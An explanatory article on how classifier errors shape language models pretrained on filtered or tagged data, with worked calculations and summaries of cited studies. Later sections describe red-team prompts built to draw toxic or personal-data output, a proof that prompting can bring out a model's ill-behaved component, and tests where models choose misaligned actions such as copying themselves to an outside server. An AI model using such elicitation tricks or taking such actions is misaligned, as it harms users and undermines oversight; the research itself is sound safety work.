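# How classifier errors affect language models trained on filtered text and on tagged text

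## What filtering and tagging do with a misclassified document

Large language models get most of what they know from pretraining, a long first phase of training on text gathered largely from the web. Some of that text is material that a developer would rather not have in the finished model, such as abusive comments or biology relevant to weapons. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so developers use a classifier, usually a much smaller model, to score how likely each text is to be this unwanted material, called the target content. The developer can then filter or tag the flagged text. Filtering deletes it before training. Tagging, also known as conditional training, keeps it in the training set but marks it with a special token, so that the model learns from the text and also learns that it differs from the rest.

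Every classifier misses some target content and flags some harmless text. How each error affects the trained model depends on whether flagged documents are filtered out or tagged, because of how pretraining uses a document.

### From text to training signal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a document it assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the standard objective as the log-likelihood of each document, which is a sum over its tokens:

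log p(document) = Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The negative of each term is the loss at that position. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69. The sum has no term for whether a sentence is true or polite. A model trained on insults gets better at predicting them, and also at producing them, because it writes by drawing from its own predictions.

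Before any filtering or tagging, a classifier typically gives each document a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold and flags everything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the target content but also flags more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who filtered biology text in *Deep Ignorance*, deliberately erred towards flagging too much.

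Real filters are often cruder than a single score. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found word lists and lists of banned websites alongside toxicity classifiers. A pipeline can combine these methods. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter that first checks documents for terms on a blocklist, then sends only those with at least two such terms to a classifier with a threshold.

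Filters also differ in how much text they judge at once. O'Brien and colleagues judge whole documents. Korbak and colleagues score prose sentence by sentence and computer code line by line. Rathi and Radford (2026) judge single tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The same mistakes occur at every size, so "missed document" and "wrongly flagged document" can stand for errors on sentences and tokens too.

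### One forum page under each treatment

Suppose that on one page of a gardening forum, someone asks which compost suits tomatoes, two people give sensible answers, and another calls the asker an idiot. The developer wants a model that does not write abuse. We assume for now that the classifier labels every sentence correctly.

The bluntest filter removes the whole page. Korbak and colleagues average the toxicity scores of a page's sentences. If the average is low enough, the page contributes its log-likelihood to the training objective. Otherwise it contributes zero, which changes no weights and is therefore equivalent to deleting the page. Averaging may let a rude sentence through if the page also has three polite ones. In practice, they discard the flagged pages and repeat the remaining ones until the model has trained on the planned number of tokens, so repeats of other pages replace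 the forum page.

A token-level filter can keep the compost advice and drop only the insult. Rathi and Radford do this in two ways. With loss masking, the insult stays in the text as context for what follows, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also masks the loss, but replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see the insult even as context. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the masked words from their surroundings.

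Tagging keeps the whole page in the training data. Korbak and colleagues put a control token before each sentence, "good" if the sentence passes the threshold and "bad" if it fails. The question and the two answers get the good token, and the insult gets the bad one. Training then runs as usual. When the model is in use, the developer starts its input with the good token and sets the probability of the bad token to zero, so that the model cannot switch into the other mode. About 1% of sentences, picked at random, get no token, so the model also trains on some untagged text.

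Why should one token have so much influence? Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple illustration. Suppose that a corpus mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without tags has to infer from the text so far which source it is dealing with, and its prediction is a weighted average of the two:

p(next token | text) = p(next token | text, Wikipedia) × p(Wikipedia | text) + p(next token | text, Reddit) × p(Reddit | text)

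In an invented example, "lol" has a probability of 0.0001 as the next token on Wikipedia and 0.02 on Reddit, and the text so far is 90% likely to be from Wikipedia and 10% likely to be from Reddit. The untagged model gives "lol" a probability of about 0.002, nearly all of which comes from the 10% chance of Reddit. A few chatty sentences in the prompt would raise that probability. If the model instead receives the source as an input, and that input is "Wikipedia", the probability stays at 0.0001 even when the earlier text looks more like Reddit.

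Tagging works the same way, with "good" and "bad" tokens in place of the two websites. After the good token, the model imitates the text that followed that token in training. It learns what "good" means only from that text, so it also learns the classifier's mistakes.

Later work has varied the scheme. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, insert a harm tag at random positions inside flagged passages and leave safe text untagged. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, place a mark directly before hazardous sentences in biology text. They later train the model to refuse hazardous questions that come without the mark, and they never supply the mark when the model is in use. Castillo and colleagues replace the good and bad tokens with a vocabulary of hundreds of features, which reach the model through a channel separate from the text. In the first two schemes,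 harmless text has no mark, and the model normally operates without one.

### Where the misplaced text ends up

The classifier can make two kinds of error. The fourth person on the forum writes "Perhaps plastic plants are more your level", an insult that scores low because it contains no rude words. It is a missed document, or false negative. Another member recommends soapy water against aphids, calls them "little bastards" and wants them all dead by Friday. This post scores high although it is only gardening advice, so it is a wrongly flagged document, or false positive.

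| | Filtering | Tagging |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed document** (the polite-sounding insult) | Stays in the training set. The model trains on it as ordinary text. | Stays in the training set with the good token or no mark. The model trains on it as an example of normal output. |
| **Wrongly flagged document** (the aphid advice) | Leaves the training set or adds nothing to the loss. The model loses whatever it would have taught. | Stays in the training set under the bad token or harm mark. The model can learn its content, but links it to a mode that the developer avoids in use. |

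The top row is almost the same for filtering and tagging. Under filtering, missed documents remain available for ordinary pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER*. Tagging doesn't catch them either, because it relies on the same classifier to assign the bad token. If anything, the result is slightly worse in the scheme with two tokens, because the insult is then explicitly marked as good.

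Filtering and tagging have different effects in the bottom row. Filtering removes the wrongly flagged documents, which leaves less text to train on. The loss is easy to see in the experiments in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), because the model gets only a single pass over its data. Tagging keeps the aphid advice in training, so the model may well learn about soapy water. But it may produce the advice less readily, because the advice appeared only with the bad token. That token also ends up marking a mixture of abuse and pest control, which could blur the contrast that tagging depends on.

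A classifier splits the text into two streams. The unflagged stream is the text the classifier doesn't flag, which is the entire training set under filtering and the text with the good token or no mark under tagging. The flagged stream is the rest. Filtering deletes this text, while tagging keeps it in the training set, marked as flagged. Documents the classifier should have flagged but missed contaminate the unflagged stream, and wrongly flagged documents dilute the flagged stream.

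### Counting the mistakes

An email spam filter makes both kinds of mistake. Recall is the share of target content that the classifier flags, or for email, the share of arriving spam that lands in the spam folder. Precision is the share of flagged text that is target content, or for email, the share of the spam folder that is spam. Google notes in its introductory machine learning course that improving one often worsens the other, which is expected given how the threshold works.

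A classifier's precision is easier to check than its recall. Reading the flagged documents gives a fair idea of precision, but measuring recall requires searching the unflagged documents for target content the classifier missed. In a pretraining corpus, the unflagged text runs to billions of words and contains very little target content, so a developer has to estimate recall from a labeled sample that may not be representative.

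The base rate is the share of the whole corpus that is target content. When it is low, a classifier can have high recall but low precision, just as a smoke alarm that hardly ever misses a fire can still go off mostly for burnt toast, because fires are rare. A low base rate also makes accuracy useless as a measure. As Google points out, if a class makes up 1% of cases, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The false positive rate is the share of harmless text that the classifier flags. Together, the base rate, recall and false positive rate determine how much target and harmless text each stream contains.

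None of these numbers describes which texts the classifier gets wrong. Two classifiers can each misclassify one document in fifty, one making random errors across all documents and the other making systematic errors, such as misclassifying only documents written in Cyrillic. A filter that relies on the second classifier could remove every Cyrillic document from the training data.

Classifier errors can be random or systematic. With a recall of 98%, random errors leave 2% of the target content on every topic unflagged, while systematic errors may leave all the target content on one small topic unflagged. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes errors that are completely random, errors whose probability depends only on the item's true class, and errors whose probability also depends on the item's features. A classifier that misses 2% of abuse and wrongly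 flags 0.1% of everything else, with no pattern within either group, makes errors of the second kind, which still count as random here. Systematic errors are the third kind, which depend on features such as topic, dialect or style.

A word list will make systematic errors because it treats every harmless use of a listed word the same way. The problem also appears more widely. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over web text, removal rates varied with the gender and origin of the people mentioned.

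### Two goals and their tests

Whether a given error matters depends on the developer's goal. One goal is knowledge absence, meaning that the model lacks the target knowledge, so neither clever prompting nor a modest amount of further training brings it out. This is the natural goal for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The other goal is behavioral control, meaning that the model does not produce target content in normal use, whatever it knows. Tagging aims only at behavioral control, since the model trains on the flagged text.

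Tests of whether a model lacks certain knowledge usually start with exam questions. For biology, they commonly use WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of four-option questions on topics related to biological threats. In the usual scoring method, described in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), the model's answer is whichever letter from A to D it gives the highest score as the next token. The test result is the percentage of answers that are right, which would be 25% for blind guessing.

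Some of the questions can be answered correctly without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They therefore set aside the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together and each answer is given its own probability. Rathi and Radford, who use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, also measure the loss on medical text and have another model grade free-form answers. They caution that measuring the loss favors loss masking, which acts directly on the loss.

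A low score can still mislead, because a model may have knowledge that its answers don't show. So researchers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on text from the target domain to see how fast the knowledge returns. If the knowledge was only suppressed, a little training should bring it back, whereas a model that never had it must learn it from the new text. Glarou and Jaggi count how many tokens of medical text a filtered model needs before its loss on such text matches that of an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues track benchmark accuracy through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Enough training will teach almost any model almost anything, so these tests measure how much training it takes to regain the knowledge, and a developer has to judge whether that amount is large enough.

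The basic measure of behavioral control is the rate of unwanted output. Korbak and colleagues draw 4,096 samples from a model and score them with the same classifier that labeled the training data. They also have a second language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output. This runs for ten rounds, and the more successful prompts are more likely to serve as examples for new ones. Reusing the classifier is convenient, but if it misses the plastic-plants insult in the corpus, it will also miss one like it in the model's output, so systematic misses of that kind may never show up in the measured rate. A separate judge or human readers would be a better check.

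Models that answer requests also need to be tested on how often they comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Both measurements are needed because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first. Maini and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies, and test for needless refusals on 300 harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects. Lee and colleagues compare how often a model refuses hazardous biology questions with how often it refuses ordinary virology questions that resemble them.

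## One classifier and two models: a calculated example

The base rate, recall and false positive rate are enough to calculate what each stream contains. In this example, 1% of a corpus of a million documents is target content, and the classifier has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless documents. The numbers are invented, but a classifier with these error rates would be a good one.

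### Sorting a million documents

The corpus has 10,000 target documents and 990,000 harmless ones. The classifier flags 9,500 of the target documents and misses 500. It also flags 19,800 (2%) of the harmless documents and leaves the other 970,200 unflagged.

| | Target documents | Harmless documents | Total | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unflagged stream** | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 | 0.05% |
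| **Flagged stream** | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 | 32% |
| **Whole corpus** | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The classifier labels 98% of the documents correctly, but two thirds of the documents it flags are harmless. Harmless documents outnumber target documents 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than correctly flagging nearly all of the target documents.

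To repeat the calculation with other numbers, write π for the base rate, β for the miss rate (one minus the recall) and α for the false positive rate. Missed documents make up πβ of the corpus, and harmless documents that pass make up (1−π)(1−α). The target share of the unflagged stream is therefore

πβ / (πβ + (1−π)(1−α)) = 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.9702) ≈ 0.05%

and the target share of the flagged stream, which is the classifier's precision, is

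π(1−β) / (π(1−β) + (1−π)α) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198) ≈ 32%

When target content is rare, the first expression is close to πβ, so halving the miss rate halves the contamination of the unflagged stream, and the false positive rate hardly affects it. The false positive rate has a much larger effect on the flagged stream. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text instead of 2%, its precision would rise from 32% to 49%.

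Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, as *PhreshPhish* (2025) shows with detectors for phishing websites. At 90% recall, the best detector had a precision of about 97% when 24% of the pages were phishing, 54% when 1% were, and 9% when 0.05% were. Those figures imply a false positive rate below 1% in every case, so precision fell mainly because a smaller share of the pages were phishing.

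This makes published scores hard to apply to a corpus. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of several classifiers for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best classifier scored 0.96, and a smaller one that needed little enough compute to run over a whole pretraining corpus scored 0.94. The invented classifier would also score 0.96 on a test set split evenly between target content and harmless text, but on the million documents, with the same error rates, it scores 0.48.

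The 19,800 wrongly flagged documents are unlikely to be a random sample of the harmless text. The same rule produces false positives and correct detections, so the two share features. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) makes this point about datasets that a detector defines. Most of the false positives from a filter for hazardous biology will be about ordinary biology. Losing 2% of the harmless text could therefore mean losing a much larger part of a few closely related subjects.

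### The same unflagged stream in both models

Suppose a developer uses this classifier to train two models. The filtered model trains on the 970,700 unflagged documents. The tagged model trains on the same 970,700 documents, with the good token or no mark, and on the 29,300 flagged documents, with the bad token.

The 500 missed documents are therefore in both training sets, among the same harmless text, so switching from filtering to tagging doesn't help with them. Replacing the deleted text with repeats of the remaining documents doesn't help either, because the missed documents are repeated at the same rate as the others. In the example, the model would read the 500 missed documents about 515 times in total, still 0.05% of all document readings.

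Unlike the filtered model, the tagged model also learns from the flagged documents. An ideal learner would reproduce exactly the text that followed each token in training, so this would make no difference in normal use. After the good token, it would write just as the filtered model does, including text like the missed documents. (A similar result has been proved in general form for image generators trained on wrong labels.) A real model, however, uses one set of weights for both tokens, so some of the facts and phrasing it learns from the 9,500 caught documents may be available after the good token too. It also learns from the 19,800 harmless documents removed from the filtered model's training data.

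### A prompt that resembles target content

With no prompt, an ideal learner in good mode would begin a target document about once in 1,940 attempts, or 0.05% of the time. But people give models prompts, and a prompt that is much more typical of target content than of other content would make a target document much more likely.

Suppose an opening occurs in 60% of target documents and 0.01% of harmless ones. In the whole corpus, 6,000 target documents and 99 harmless documents start this way. A model trained on everything without tags should therefore assign a probability of 6,000/6,099, or about 98%, that a text with this opening is target content. The unflagged stream contains 300 of these target documents and 97 of the harmless ones, so after the good token the probability is 300/397, or about 76%. Although the classifier caught 95% of the target content, the good token only lowers the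 probability for this prompt from 98% to 76%.

The effect is easier to follow in odds. The opening is 6,000 times as common in target documents as in harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds of target content by 6,000:

odds after the opening = odds before the opening × (0.60 / 0.0001)

In the whole corpus, the odds of target content go from 1 to 99 before the opening to about 61 to 1 after it. In the unflagged stream, they go from 1 to 1,940 to about 3 to 1. The classifier divides the odds by (1−α)/β, about 20, for any prompt. For a neutral prompt, this reduces the chance of target content from 1% to 0.05%. For a prompt that starts at 61 to 1, target content is still more likely than harmless text. Making harmless text more likely would require a recall above 98.4%, and reducing the chance of target content to 10% would require about 99.8%.

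Longer prompts can push the odds further. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, whose weights change with the prompt. They prove that if the ill-behaved component has any weight, some prompt will make the model behave much like that component. The proof requires the two components to differ enough that sentences typical of the ill-behaved one keep shifting the odds towards it. In the example, one further sentence that is 20 times as common in target documents as in harmless ones would cancel the classifier's entire effect.

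The odds are also 300 to 97 for the filtered model, because it trained on the same unflagged stream. But if it treats the opening as the start of a target document, it can draw on only 500 target documents, while the tagged model has trained on all 10,000. How much this matters probably depends on the target. A model may need few examples to learn to insult people, since it can learn most of the necessary language from ordinary text. But 500 scattered documents about a laboratory technique could easily leave out a crucial step.

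An early experiment tested both treatments on prompts of this kind. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) further trained copies of GPT-2, a small pretrained OpenAI model, on about 150,000 documents. They trained one copy only on nontoxic documents and another on documents that each began with a token marking them as toxic or nontoxic. When generating text, the second copy received the nontoxic token. They then gave each model the first halves of real sentences from the web and drew 25 continuations for each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

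| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Original GPT-2** | 88% | 48% |
| **Further training with tokens** | 84% | 44% |
| **Further training on non-toxic text only** | 59% | 23% |

The token made little difference, and training on non-toxic text alone helped much more. Missed documents can't explain this gap, since the calculation gives both treatments the same odds. More likely, GPT-2 had already been trained on untagged web text, including toxic passages, and the short extra run wasn't enough to make it rely on a new token. The experiment is weak evidence about tagging from the start of pretraining, but it does show that a toxic prompt can lead the model to produce toxic text despite either treatment.

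The 76% figure assumes that, for both target and harmless documents, the classifier's error rate doesn't depend on the opening, so it misses 5% of target documents with or without it. In practice, an opening this distinctive would probably help the classifier. If it missed only 1% of the target documents that start this way, 60 would remain beside the 97 harmless ones, and the chance would be 38%. But the classifier would then probably flag more of the harmless documents with this opening. If it flagged half of them, the chance would rise to 55%. If it flagged every document with the opening, the unflagged stream would have no examples of it, and the model would have to generalize from similar text.

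### Lowering the threshold

Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold until recall reaches 99%, which raises the false positive rate to 8%. The classifier misses 100 target documents instead of 500, so the unflagged stream is 0.01% target content. Of the unflagged documents with the distinctive opening, 60 are target documents and 91 are harmless, so the chance that target content follows the opening falls from 76% to 40%.

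The flagged stream grows from 29,300 documents to 89,100, and only 11% of those are target content. The developer catches 400 more target documents but also flags 59,400 more harmless ones, about 150 for each additional target document.

The filtered model loses all this harmless text, while the tagged model keeps it under a bad token, which now marks text that is 89% harmless. Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how much the developer values the lost text. Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering can be worthwhile in large enough models because it removes nearly all of the target content and a smaller proportion of the rest. However, it raises the loss on the text they want the model to know.

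### When the target is spread through the corpus

Some targets are much more common than 1%. For instance, a developer might want a model that knows little about people or about AI. These targets are diffuse, meaning that they appear in many kinds of documents and have no clear boundary.

The topics of web pages give a rough idea of how common writing about people is. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics in *Organize the Web*. Entertainment, politics, sports, health, social life and religion together made up about 39% of it. Not every page on health is about people, and people also appear on pages about history or crime, but this share makes a base rate of 40% plausible.

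At that base rate, 400,000 of the million documents are target documents. The original classifier catches 380,000 of them, misses 20,000, and wrongly flags 12,000 harmless documents. Its precision is now 97%, so false positives are hardly a problem. But the unflagged stream is 3.3% target content, more than three times the share in the unfiltered corpus of the first example.

| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Share of corpus flagged | Target share of flagged stream | Target share of unflagged stream | Chance of target content after the opening |
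|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 2.9% | 32% | 0.05% | 76% |
| 1% | 99% | 8% | 8.9% | 11% | 0.01% | 40% |
| 40% | 95% | 2% | 39% | 97% | 3.3% | 99.5% |
| 40% | 99% | 8% | 44% | 89% | 0.7% | 98% |

To get the unflagged stream back to 0.05% at a base rate of 40%, with 2% false positives, the classifier would need a recall of about 99.92%. Recall that high may be impossible to measure for a diffuse target, because labelers don't agree closely enough on what belongs to it. Wettig and colleagues used a large language model to label pages for training their classifier. The language model was at least 75% confident about the topic on 86% of pages, but about 2% of its answers on those pages changed when the researchers reordered the categories and examples in its instructions.

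In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a filter for a real diffuse target, writing about AI. They wanted to know whether models behave worse after being trained on text about AI systems that behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents.

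Their filter is a list of terms in nine categories. Any term from four of the categories is enough to flag a document:

- fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet
- AI safety organizations
- AI companies
- general AI vocabulary such as "LLM" and "transformer"

The other categories work in combination, flagging a document if it contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative term, such as "kills", "manipulates" or "dangerous". The two words can be anywhere in the document, and capitalization doesn't matter. Applied literally, these rules would remove a page about electrical transformers, or a review that calls a robot vacuum cleaner dangerous on stairs.

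The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged documents with repeats of other documents, so the pretraining run of 500 billion tokens contained 453.5 billion unique tokens. One of the removed documents was a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. Another was a podcast transcript. In it, the host mostly advertises a free networking course, and his guest then says that humans would be in permanent "genocidal conflict" with any other species as intelligent as themselves.

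Whether such removals are errors depends on the filter's target. A neutral article about machine learning is a correct detection if the target is all writing about AI, but a false positive if the target is only writing about AI that behaves badly. Tice and colleagues aimed to remove most writing about AI and nearly all writing about AI that behaves badly, and they accepted low precision to do so. They say that a filter like this is probably unsuitable for production models.

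They checked recall on 529 hand-labeled documents, 230 of which showed AI or other nonhuman intelligences in conflict with people. The goal was to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. If the 230 had been a random sample not used to build the filter, catching all of them would put the true miss rate below about 1.3% with 95% confidence. But the researchers designed the list around this set, and they had found most of the 529 documents by searching for science fiction terms or looking in collections of writing on AI safety. The sample therefore probably left out stories about scheming machines that were written without the familiar terms.

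Even a low miss rate would leave a lot of text about AI in the pretraining data. The filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens. If half of those were really about AI and the filter missed 1% of all text about AI, about 235 million tokens of that text would remain.

Filtering still changed the model's behavior. The test consisted of 4,174 invented situations in which an AI must choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as copying itself to an outside server. On questions based on articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions based on a textbook, the rates were 40% and 22%. After further training as an assistant, the unfiltered model averaged 0.49 on seven tests of general ability and the filtered model 0.48, so the many false positives did little damage that those tests could detect.

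It is hard to say which removals caused the improvement, since the filter deleted neutral writing about AI and unrelated pages along with portrayals of malicious AI. Adding documents also worked better than removing them. A model trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of its training data, chose the misaligned action on only 9% of the article questions and 6% of the textbook questions. Filtering the corpus as well improved the results only slightly, and most of that improvement disappeared after the model was trained as an assistant. If this holds more widely, a developer who cares only about behavior may not need to find every document about a topic that is spread across the corpus.

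### When the misses are all on one subject

All these calculations use averages, which describe the training data well only if the errors are spread evenly. The 10,000 target documents in the first example might cover 20 subtopics, with 500 documents on each. If the 500 misses are random, about 25 documents on every subtopic get through. But the classifier could instead catch everything on 19 subtopics and miss every document on the twentieth, perhaps because those documents use an unusual vocabulary. In both cases, recall is 95% and target content makes up 0.05% of the unflagged stream. In the second case, however, the filter removes nothing on one subtopic, and the model trains on all 500 of its documents.

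Suppose a prompt about that subtopic uses an opening that occurs in 60% of the subtopic's documents, in no other target documents and in 0.01% of harmless ones. In the unfiltered corpus, a text with this opening has about a 75% chance of being target content. If the classifier misses target documents at random, filtering lowers that chance to 13%, because only 15 target documents with the opening remain beside 97 harmless ones. If the classifier misses the whole subtopic, all 300 target documents with the opening remain, and the chance is still about 76%. Tagging would then put the good token on all 300.

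Real filters differ in what they catch. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the most frequent matches for one word list were about pornography, while those for another were about racism and misogyny. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged. The word list that mostly matched pornography removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Some of that gap may reflect what the list was meant to catch, since across all the word lists and toxicity classifiers in the study, the Western women whose mentions were removed were most often pornographic actors. But filtering with this list would still leave less text about women to train a model on.

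A developer could run two classifiers and flag any document that either one flags. If each misses 5% of the target content and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25%, or 25 documents in the example instead of 500. The false positive rate would roughly double, to about 4%. But if both classifiers were trained on the same labeled examples, and those examples omitted the twentieth subtopic, both might miss all 500 of its documents.

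## Toxicity, personal data and code style: filtering and tagging with the same scorer

If a model learned its training data perfectly, filtering and tagging with the same classifier would leave it equally likely to produce target content in normal use. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared the two methods on models trained from scratch. Their models were tiny by today's standards, with 124 million parameters each, the same as the smallest GPT-2. Each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount scaling research then recommended for that size.

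### Three scorers and their thresholds

The comparison covers three kinds of target content, each with its own scorer. For toxicity, Detoxify, a neural classifier trained on online comments that people had rated, estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic. For personal data, Scrubadub detects patterns such as email addresses and credit card numbers, as well as the names of people, places and organizations. The score is the number of finds per character. For code style, pycodestyle counts violations of PEP 8, the style guide for Python code, and the score is the number of violations per character.

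These scorers are unlikely to make the same kinds of errors. PEP 8 is mostly a set of rules that a program can check, so pycodestyle should rarely be wrong, although a violation on one line can depend on the lines before it. Scrubadub's rules are much broader than most people's idea of personal data. "The Seine flows through Paris" would probably count as personal data under them because it contains two place names. Detoxify's task is the hardest, since people disagree about what is toxic.

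| | **Text gets the good token if** | **Filter keeps a document if its average is below** |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxicity** | the sentence scores at most 0.00056 | 0.00078 |
| **Personal data** | the sentence has no finds | about one find per 3,500 characters |
| **Code style** | the line has no violations | about one violation per 420 characters |

Korbak and colleagues chose these thresholds by training models at several settings and comparing the scores of each model's output with a measure of its general ability. The toxicity thresholds are strict. In the comments on a summary posted to the forum LessWrong, they explain that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token, and the rest got the bad one. The filter kept the best-scoring 25% of documents, so the model went through them about four times.

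At that setting, the gardening page would still be over the threshold despite its three polite sentences. A single sentence with a toxicity score of 0.5 pushes the average score over the threshold in any document shorter than about 640 sentences, and the average document, at about 1,700 tokens, was much shorter than that.

Almost everything the scorer flagged must have been harmless. If 4% of the sentences were toxic and all of them got the bad token, 91 of every 95 sentences with that token would be harmless, a precision of about 4%. The bad token would mark something close to ordinary web text, and the good token would mark an unusually mild part of it. Korbak and colleagues report that their models still tended to write toxic text after the bad token.

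### Lower scores at little cost

The model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with tagging, about a thirteenth as high. Tagging also had the lowest score of all the methods on personal data. Filtering did best on code style and was competitive on the other two tasks. Korbak and colleagues tried three further methods, which either push the model away from flagged text or give more weight to better-scoring text, but none did as well across the three tasks.

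The researchers measured general ability by comparing each model's predictions with those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, on text that GPT-3 had written. On personal data and code style, filtering produced the model whose predictions differed most from GPT-3's. Tagging offered the best trade-off on toxicity, and no other method beat it on both measures on the other two tasks.

They also fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks. The toxicity models averaged 72.1 points with ordinary training, 71.4 with tagging and 71.0 with filtering. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On programming problems, however, filtering did at least as well as tagging, and it was the only method to match ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

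The tagged model learned most of what it knew from text under the bad token, but it could still use much of that knowledge after the good token, which was the setting for the comparison with GPT-3. Wrongly flagging documents did little measurable harm here, even at a false positive rate that would be very harmful in a filter without repeats. However, the tagged model used a narrower range of words than the ordinary model.

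Tagging worked better when it was used from the start of training than when it was added later. Korbak and colleagues trained models normally for the first half of training and with tags for the second half. On personal data, these models ended with a worse score than a model trained with tags throughout (0.0018 against 0.0013). The gap was larger when only the last tenth of training used tags. This supports the explanation that Gehman and colleagues' nontoxic token did so little because GPT-2 had already learned from untagged text.

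### Prompts that bring the content back

InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, wrote the adversarial prompts. After ten rounds, the tagged models' average scores on toxicity and personal data were still up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models. Filtering was similarly robust. But every method's scores were still rising in the tenth round.

The most successful prompt against the ordinary toxicity model was a string of obscenities, which drew replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96. The best prompt against the tagged model, also an insult, reached only 0.16. On personal data, the tagged model did worse. A list of invented email addresses led it to produce about one detected item of personal data every 17 characters, while the best prompt against the ordinary model, the word "Twitter:", produced one every 28. The attacker may have been luckier against the tagged model, but the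 good token did not stop that model from continuing an obvious pattern.

Missed documents probably don't explain this, at least by Scrubadub's standard. Any sentence in which it found an address got the bad token, so the model saw hardly any address lists with the good token. The model must have carried the pattern over from text with the bad token, or from the 1% of sentences that had no token. The score also matches the harm only loosely, because invented addresses such as "user2@aol.com" count the same as real ones.

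### A comparison without missed documents

Since the scorers that labeled the data also graded the output, the labels contain no errors at all by the standard of the test.

The leftover scores therefore mainly measure how well the model follows the good token. Every training sentence with that token scored at most 0.00056 for toxicity, so a model that imitated these sentences perfectly would also average at most about 0.00056. This limit is approximate because the scorer judged the output in longer pieces. The tagged model averaged 0.0011, so at least half of its score comes from imperfect learning. The score doesn't measure how many subtle insults Detoxify missed.

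The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of deleting text from the effect of marking it. Tags were applied to single sentences or lines, while the filter removed whole documents, and the thresholds differed. For personal data and code style, the filter kept some documents in which the scorer found personal data or style violations, while the good token was placed only before sentences or lines in which it found none. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging worked much better on these small units than on whole documents. Filtering might also have worked better if it had deleted single sentences.

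Code style is an exception, because filtering worked better than tagging there despite its more lenient threshold. Style may be a property of a whole file more than of a single line. A tidy programmer writes tidy code throughout a file, and whether a line is correctly indented depends on the lines around it. If so, line-by-line tags would lose information that a file's average score retains, even if the scorer made no mistakes.

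The experiments with different thresholds can't separate the two kinds of error either, because moving the threshold changes both. To separate them, a researcher would have to change labels in one direction at a time and compare the output using a different judge.

### What people make of the scores

Researchers have continued to score a model's output with the same classifier that filtered its training data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) compares a method for reducing toxicity with a filter that uses Detoxify, which also scores the output. The paper describes this setup as the best case for the filter.

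An earlier study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), asked people to check such grades. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, and then used the same scorer on the models' output. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5.

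| **Documents removed** | **Share of documents kept** | **Toxic prompts** | **Non-toxic prompts** |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Welbl and colleagues then showed people 300 continuations for each method, with at least three raters for each text. The raters agreed that filtering and the other methods made the output less toxic, and they also tended to prefer the models with better average scores. The scorer is therefore of some use for ranking methods, even when the methods themselves rely on it.

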